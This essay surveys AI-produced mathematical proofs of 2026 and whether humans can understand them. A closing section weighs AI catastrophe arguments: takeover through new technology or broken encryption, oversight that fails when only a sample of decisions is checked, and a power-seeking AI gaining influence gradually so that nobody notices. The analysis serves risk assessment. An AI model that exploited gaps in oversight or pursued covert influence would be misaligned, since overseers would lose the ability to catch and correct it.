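Two weeks is too little time to tell whether people will fully understand the proof. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, in three papers written for other mathematicians, and experts still needed several years to write out accounts that satisfied everyone. Aaronson expects distilling the Riemann proof to take years as well.

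The proof's structure is encouraging because people can divide it into parts, which was not clear when it came out as 17 million lines of code. Ten days later, Liu had divided it into six parts and briefly explained how they fit together, and a reader can already say why the chain has the length it has. People had a lot of help from AI models in getting this far. That counts against a ceiling on human understanding, because it means the systems that made the proof hard to follow can also make it easier to follow.

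The harder test is whether specialists can soon, without that help, explain why each of the six parts works, identify which assumptions matter, and apply the method to a problem that no AI has already solved with it. If they still can't after years of work, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis will become the first serious evidence that some mathematics is accessible to machines but not to humans.

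## Other proofs made by AI and by computer search

The Riemann proof first appeared as 17 million lines of code that nobody had read. Some other famous results that AI systems produced in 2026 were far easier to follow, and one fits in a social media post. Mathematicians had also been dealing for half a century with computer-made proofs that no person could read in full.

### Unit distances

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of 1, each point has four others at distance 1. At distance √65 it has 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 therefore gives about eight pairs per point instead of two. Some other distances give even more pairs, but the gain grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that the same limit holds for every arrangement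 of points.

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in a single attempt. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains the nine mathematicians' own version of the proof and comments by each of them. The points of a grid correspond to numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with numbers from an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems. The whole argument takes a few pages for a reader who has taken a graduate course in algebraic number theory.

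The nine also simplified the proof, since the model had kept track of many primes where one was enough. Their version gives n^(1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸) pairs. Ignoring constant factors, that is ten times n only when n has about 1.6 × 10³⁷ digits. Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon raised the exponent to 1.014114, which reduces the number of digits needed to 71 (Senger, 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*). Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, other researchers had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. People could therefore explain this proof and use it elsewhere almost at once. By June, the proof had also been written in Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes one version of 14,831 lines and another of about 33,000, both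 of which assume two older theorems without proving them.

Humans could probably have found the counterexample too. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for one in larger number systems, but he limited their size because letting them grow is daunting and often leads nowhere. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's. They had no reason to try, because most people believed Erdős was right.

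*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a second AI system, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and cut off from the internet, later reached the same central construction in a 22-page draft. The system's developers already knew the conjecture was false, so they knew the problem was worth attempting. Wood's belief can no longer be tested, but the case fits a shortage of attention better than a shortage of ability.

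### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map sends each point (x, y, z) to another point by formulas that only add and multiply. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, one can reverse the map within a small enough region around any point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that one can then reverse the whole map, for complex numbers and in any number of dimensions.

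On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, who later released the Riemann proof, announced a counterexample that he had found with Claude. With u = 1 + xy, it sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

```
first:    u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
second:   y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
third:    2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the result doesn't determine which point it came from. A patient school pupil can check the three points by hand. Yates notes in *Presenter's Friend* that the counterexample took up 216 characters of Alpöge's post. Someone had checked it in Lean by the next morning, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz independently verified it in another proof assistant, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

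At first nobody could explain why it worked. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, wanted "to be able to tell a story" about it. Over a thousand coefficients in the determinant have to cancel, which is several times the number of adjustable coefficients in the formulas.

Terence Tao posted an explanation, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), two days after the announcement. The explanation starts from the map that multiplies a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic.

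1. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, A × B × C. It can therefore come from the pairs (A, BC), (B, AC) or (C, AB), which is why three different points can go to the same place.
2. Tao allows only pairs in which the linear and quadratic expressions have no root in common. A small change then cannot swap one root for another, so nearby pairs always have different products, and one can reverse the map locally.
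3. These pairs form a space with too many dimensions, so he keeps only those whose product satisfies one further condition. For the right condition, the remaining pairs match the points of ordinary three-dimensional space exactly, by polynomial formulas.

Tao could verify the last step but had no fully satisfying geometric reason for it. David Speyer gave a geometric explanation on 23 July, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve, according to Gao (2026) in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. Gao then extended the idea to every dimension above two. By September, van den Essen had published an elementary way to find a counterexample in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

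### Results that were harder to read

In August Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, meaning that one can cover it with patches whose complex coordinates fit together consistently. Heinz Hopf had raised the question in 1947. The paper, written with Claude, is nearly 100 pages long. In *Transformation*, Kakaes quotes the Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid, who called it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge agreed, and said he had been too excited to explain the result clearly.

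Philip Engel of the University of Illinois Chicago wrote a streamlined account and did enough of the computations to convince himself. Boris Alexeev at OpenAI also proved a version of the statement formally. But Abouzaid said in September that mathematicians had only just begun to digest the proof and relate it to the formal one. People had missed the structure partly because an influential 1996 paper claimed it could not exist.

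The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems is whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that it can, if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, up to a century of agent time, and exchanged almost five million messages. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars.

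The strategy came from two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who add up an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows to get one with a singularity. In their results, the force needed to drive the combined flow was not smooth, and the agents overcame that obstacle. Specialists knew the strategy before they saw the proof, so the proof should be easier to learn than one with an unfamiliar strategy.

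Hurry again made matters worse. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had used AI to prove related results and wanted time to write a better account, but they published early because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster called one of their three papers "AI slop" and apologised for it.

### Hundreds of results in October

On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that its model had attempted. It claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results each came from one prompt to one agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000.

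Only 42% had a complete Lean proof, and four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. McBurnett checked all the Lean files for consistency but says he did not understand any of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better explanations in future releases.

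A proof may be readable even if nobody has read it. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a controlled test called First Proof, in which mathematicians supplied ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had never put online. Expert referees graded the answers of four AI systems for correctness and clarity. For seven problems, at least one answer needed no more than minor revisions.

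### Computer proofs before 2026

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They showed that every map contains at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then spent over a thousand hours checking that none of these can occur in a smallest map that needs a fifth colour. Anyone can learn how the proof works, but nobody has checked all the arrangements by hand. In the 1990s a second team reduced the number to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq. There is still no proof that people can check without a computer.

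Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved a different colouring problem in 2016. The problem is to colour the whole numbers from 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible up to 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 onwards. A list of 7,824 colours, which takes up less than a kilobyte, proves that it is possible up to 7,824. To prove that it is impossible from 7,825, a supercomputer split the problem into almost a trillion cases and ruled them all out in two days. The resulting proof took up about 200 terabytes. Computers have checked it, but it does not explain why 7,825 is the first impossible case.

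The proof of the fifth busy beaver value in 2024 lies between these extremes, since general methods settled nearly all of its cases.

Chess endgame tables give perfect play without giving any reasons. A program lists every checkmate, then every position from which a player can force one of these on the next move, and so on backwards. The seven-piece tables cover over 400 trillion positions. People can still learn something from such tables. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne played a queen against a rook while a computer defended from a table, and failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allow. After some weeks of study he tried again from a different position and won the rook on the fiftieth move. Nobody has learned to play the hardest seven-piece endings this way.

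### Untidy proofs and proofs with no short form

| Result | Found by | Length | Computer check | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four colours, 1976 | people, with a computer for the cases | nearly 2,000 cases, later 633 | 2005 | the plan only |
| Red and blue numbers, 2016 | computer search | 200 terabytes | 2016 | none |
| Unit distances, May 2026 | one AI model | a few pages | by June, given two older theorems | with the announcement |
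| Jacobian conjecture, July 2026 | Alpöge and Claude | 216 characters | next day | within four days |
| Six-dimensional sphere, August 2026 | Alpöge and Claude | nearly 100 pages | by early September | just begun in September |

A proof may be long only because nobody has simplified it, which is mostly why the first version of the Riemann proof was long. Such a proof is not evidence of a limit on human understanding. A proof that cannot be made short would be much better evidence, but is very hard to recognise.

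Checking every shorter text to show that none of them proves the theorem is possible in principle, but nobody can do it even for three-line texts. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10³⁴⁰ texts of 200 characters, or roughly three lines, and Lloyd's limit for the whole universe is 10¹²⁰ operations.

Length also depends on the language of the proof. Many search programs are based on a rule called resolution, which combines two statements into a third. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes, although a child can see this by counting. The 200-terabyte proof might shrink in the same way if someone found the right concept, but 7,825 looks like an accident of arithmetic, and I would not be surprised if it had no short explanation.

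Timothy Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians who rewrote the unit distance proof, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. If an expert given k bits of hints could complete the proof in time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, because an expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" might count as a one-bit hint, though a more surprising hint would count as more bits. By this measure, a four-page proof can be harder than a proof of a million lines. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs few hints and that some earlier human proofs would need many more.

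### How mathematicians judge the change

In his lecture, Tao divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI speeds up the first two most, so he expects unexplained proofs to pile up. He thinks authors should not publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and he regards a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete even if a computer has verified it. He also warns against too much polish. Human authors usually leave signs of where they struggled, so readers know where to slow down, while AI-written text can make hard steps look as easy as routine ones.

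On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists, including Tao, made a related complaint in the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They fear that companies will produce true-or-false answers faster than anyone can develop the ideas behind them. A week later the declaration had over 7,000 signatures.

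History gives them some support. Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that Abel's proof is now almost forgotten, while the concepts that Évariste Galois developed for such questions transformed algebra. But the essay also reports Tsimerman's prediction that within a few years AI will surpass people at proposing definitions and conjectures too. If so, machines may supply the concepts as well as the proofs.

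Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, answered the declaration in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of proof and understanding have always changed, and that groups of mathematicians may have to interpret what an AI produces. The unit distance and Jacobian results support him, since groups of people explained both within days. But those were famous problems with many willing readers. If one expert needed a month to understand each of the 372 results from October, the release would take 31 years of work, and the company could produce another long before then.

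Gowers fears that if fewer people spend years becoming experts, the mathematical literature could grow enormously within a decade or two while no human community understands it. This could happen even if every proof were simple enough for people to learn.

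## What the claim contributes to arguments about catastrophic risk

If mathematics grew beyond everyone's understanding, people would lose something valuable, but the theorems would not hurt them. An argument that AI could cause a catastrophe also has to explain how knowledge turns into power over people. There are three main routes:

- Unexpected technology: an AI derives technology or physics that its opponents cannot anticipate.
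- Broken protections: it defeats encryption and other defences that rest on hardness assumptions.
- Unjudgeable reasons: its reasoning becomes too hard for people to assess, so overseeing it comes down to accepting its results.

The risks from unexpected technology and broken protections require at most version 2 of the claim, in which no lesser system could find the result but others could check it. Version 1 may be enough, because an attack only has to arrive before the defence does. The risk from reasons that people cannot judge requires either version 3 or more work than people have time to check. None of these risks requires version 4, since an AI that will never know the busy beaver value S(215) could still design a weapon.

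*The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's statement of the case, accordingly doesn't rely on complete comprehension. It argues that AI will come to surpass people substantially in science, economics and war. It argues separately that developers cannot reliably control which goals an AI acquires in training. None of the four versions of the claim affects that second argument. A system could understand far more than anyone and have no dangerous goals, though a person who controlled it could still use it to do harm on purpose.

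### Unexpected technology

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would defeat humanity by methods nobody can predict. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports that they compare this to chess, where anyone can be sure of losing to the program Stockfish without knowing which moves it will play.

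A chess player at least knows the rules. For situations where people don't, Yudkowsky has used the example of sending the design for an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. Craftsmen with detailed enough drawings might build it, but the cold air would astonish them because they would not know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands.

The craftsmen could confirm that the machine worked by feeling the cold air, and later generations discovered the theory behind it. The air conditioner is an example of version 1 with a lead of several centuries. For a new weapon, a lead of only a few months might be enough.

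The example may exaggerate how much basic physics we have yet to discover. Eleventh-century scholars had no quantitative theory of heat, whereas today's physics agrees with practically every experiment on ordinary matter. An AI would more likely surprise us with unforeseen consequences of known laws. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the specific technologies in their story, such as artificial ribosomes, are speculative. They think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would push its technology close to the physical limits.

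Even if they are right, we can't tell from the prediction how long this would take. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* points out that almost nobody has tried to estimate how long an advanced AI would need to develop a given technology, or what resources it would use.

### Whether the Riemann proof is a warning sign

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing material to prove the Riemann hypothesis. His point was that an AI with a harmless goal might still seek unlimited resources. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls this scenario to explain why the hypothesis means so much to people who worry about AI. The real proof needed far less computing material than Bostrom imagined, but that does not refute his point.

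Yudkowsky called the proof the warning sign that people had named in advance. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the same methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, when weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. Enriching natural uranium to 15% takes more than four-fifths of the work needed to reach 90%, so the gap is smaller than it sounds. But nobody can calculate the remaining work for AI as physicists can for uranium.

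Williams takes the warning seriously but also says that the skill behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. A model that solves the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding. He adds that improving AI models involves similar mathematical work, so the proof could be an early sign of faster progress in AI.

Yudkowsky's argument leaves out the time and money that testing takes. Suppose a system needs a million test results to become good at some task. A proof checker that takes a second per proof can provide them in 12 days. If each result requires a week-long laboratory experiment, they take 19,000 years, or 19 years with a thousand laboratories working in parallel. AI research lies between these cases, because a model-training experiment gives a clear score but may use a lot of expensive computing time.

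### From proofs to factories

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow an AI down. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they describe a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the journey to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast. The same calculation applies to research. If experiments take up a share e of a project's time, and thinking becomes s times as fast, then:

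```
overall speed-up = 1 / (e + (1 − e)/s)
```

For thinking that is a thousand times as fast, this gives:

| Share of time spent on experiments | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 1% | 91 times |

Much therefore depends on how far an AI could reduce the experimental share. Yudkowsky and Soares think it could learn more from existing data, replace some tests with simulations, run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel, or build a device that works whichever theory is true. Engineers already do some of this when experiments are expensive. They test software constantly, but plan space probes carefully and fit them with as many instruments as they can.

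The historical examples only partly support the argument. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. People can clearly remove bottlenecks, but the project still took 13 years, and somebody had to build and test the equipment.

They also say that astronomers took eight years to test general relativity on new data, during the solar eclipse of 1919, and that the wait delayed nobody because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit. But the eight years start in 1911, when Einstein had not finished the theory and predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by half the correct amount. Bad weather and then war prevented astronomers from discovering the mistake. Einstein corrected it himself in 1915, a good example of thought replacing an experiment, but the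 best reasoner in the field had been wrong for four years, and an engineer who relied on his number during that time would have failed.

Biology is the hardest case for Yudkowsky and Soares. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes their "best wild guess" that a superintelligence would need less than a week to crack the secrets of DNA and design new forms of life. The review argues that this contradicts their book's claim that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail from the principles of evolution. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because a designer can choose organisms whose behaviour is comparatively easy to predict, while evolution does not select for predictability.

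The guess of a week still has no calculation behind it. MIRI cites protein structure prediction as a task in which AI quickly overtook people. But the best-known system, AlphaFold, learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. Those measurements allowed it to make many later experiments unnecessary. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI to write about 300 genomes for a tiny virus that infects bacteria. Sixteen of them worked, which is impressive, but the researchers could identify those 16 only through laboratory tests.

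### Broken protections

An AI could break encryption without a factory. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), the researcher Kaj Sotala listed mathematics and software security among the fields an AI could master largely without contact with the outside world, but he thought physics would probably require new experiments. The attack on HAWK and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 suggest he was right about mathematics and security.

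People can check such a discovery, but only if they see it. A hostile system would keep its method secret, and its victims might learn of it only after an attack. Replacing a cipher is also slow. In 2022 the US government set 2035 as its target for moving to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. A new cipher also does not protect messages already intercepted and stored.

However, breaking a cipher gives an attacker access but not necessarily lasting control. The attacker might read messages or forge the signature on a software update, but people could still disconnect machines and restore records from backups. Some protections also don't depend on a problem being hard to solve. If two people share a random key as long as their message and use it only once, a coded five-letter word could equally stand for HELLO or LATER, and no amount of computing could reveal which.

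Adams (2026), in *“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is*, proposes computational hardness as a better guide to what AI can do than intuitions about intelligence. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory sets no practical limit on AI, because the theory's results mainly concern exact methods that work on every instance of a problem. Adams's approach is the natural one for encryption, because designers choose keys to be hard to break. But using ciphers for safety from AI means relying on unproved assumptions that AI systems have begun to overturn.

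### Reasons that nobody can judge

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that AI systems will show complicated behaviour that "we couldn't even begin to understand". The Riemann proof was a harmless example of this. Alex Kontorovich, quoted in *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems with AI* (Golden, 2026), explains that someone who works through every line of an ordinary paper should end up with a deep understanding. Nobody gained that kind of understanding from the Riemann proof's 17 million lines of Lean.

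The lack of understanding was safe because people could state exactly what they wanted to know, and Lean could check the answer. Most plans have no such exact definition of success. Suppose an AI designs a bacterium to clean up oil spills. People can confirm in a month-long tank test that it digests oil, but they cannot list everything it must not do in the sea. They would want to judge the AI's reasons for thinking it safe. If they could not follow those reasons, even with help from a debate between AI systems, they could only accept or refuse the design.

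Oversight can fail in this way even if people can easily understand the reason for each decision. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person needs an hour to check one. Checking them all would take 1,250 people working eight hours a day. If a company checks a random 1% instead, a single disastrous decision has a 99% chance of going unchecked. This failure doesn't require the AI to have insights that humans can't reach, so evidence against version 3 does little to remove the danger.

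A company could refuse to act on anything its staff cannot judge. But it would then lose much of the benefit of a stronger system, and its competitors might be less careful.

### Outdoing rivals in an unpredictable world

Some sceptics answer that the world is too unpredictable for any intellect to control. Sotala quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that beyond a certain time horizon uncertainty dominates and more computing no longer helps. Sotala agrees that such limits exist, as in chaotic systems, but sees no reason to think people are close to them. Human brains are constrained by factors such as their energy supply and the width of the birth canal, and it would be a strange coincidence if these stopped human intelligence at the point where more of it ceased to be useful.

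Sotala's main evidence comes from a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The best participants, called superforecasters, predicted political events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others did 100 days ahead. The tournament used Brier scores, where 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst and always answering 50% earns 0.5. After a year the superforecasters scored 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the rest. He also cites research suggesting that people can handle only about three causes at a time when they imagine how a situation will develop, whereas an AI could handle far more.

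Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach nearly the opposite conclusion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think chess, where computers far outperform people, is unusual. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. In their view, much of the remaining error in such tasks is unavoidable. They also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people's power comes mostly from technology.

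The tournament's results partly support both sides. By the end of the second year the superforecasters' score had improved to 0.07, about the score someone would get by always giving the right answer a probability of 81%. Trained people can therefore improve a lot, as Sotala says, but this leaves fairly little room for an AI to do better on questions like these. Skill in mathematics also doesn't guarantee skill in forecasting. Mowshowitz reports that when Claude was asked to estimate the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Its biggest mistake, as it later recognised, was to overlook that being asked the question was itself some evidence of a proof.

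However, an AI seeking power would not have to predict everything. Better poker players win in the long run without knowing the next card. Gwern's point that small advantages compound also applies here. Sotala concludes that an AI could not write a complete plan for conquering the world in advance, but might adapt to events better and faster than its opponents. In his 2016 draft, he considered a takeover within days or weeks plausible. In the abstract of his revised manuscript, he leaves this out and concludes only that AI could still substantially improve on human intelligence.

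The poker argument assumes many rounds. If people would shut down an AI after one failed attempt to seize power, a 55% chance of winning is a poor bet. An AI with small advantages would do better to gain influence gradually, by means that nobody would notice or object to.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, both then at Harvard, argued in 2022 that AI would have a large advantage in work that brings results quickly, such as writing a program, but a much smaller one in plans that take years, because chance events accumulate. People could use AI systems with short-term goals as tools, so an AI with a long-term plan would face opponents with much the same short-term abilities. The AI could still divide its plan into many short steps and correct its course along the way, but people could correct their course too, provided that their tools were nearly as capable as the hostile AI and gave honest advice.

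Understanding AI makes a similar argument. It asks whether the best AI could become dramatically smarter than people advised by the second-best one, and expects rival companies to catch up within months. It also notes that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped win a war without gaining political power, because governments controlled the uranium plants and radio receivers. That comparison is less reassuring if AI systems already run many such plants.

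The record of 2026 mostly supports the expectation that rivals will stay close in ability. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, and they released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day in November. But both companies have unreleased models, so outsiders who need advice may have only weaker ones. Consulting several AI advisers would also add little protection if similar training had given them the same blind spots or harmful goals.
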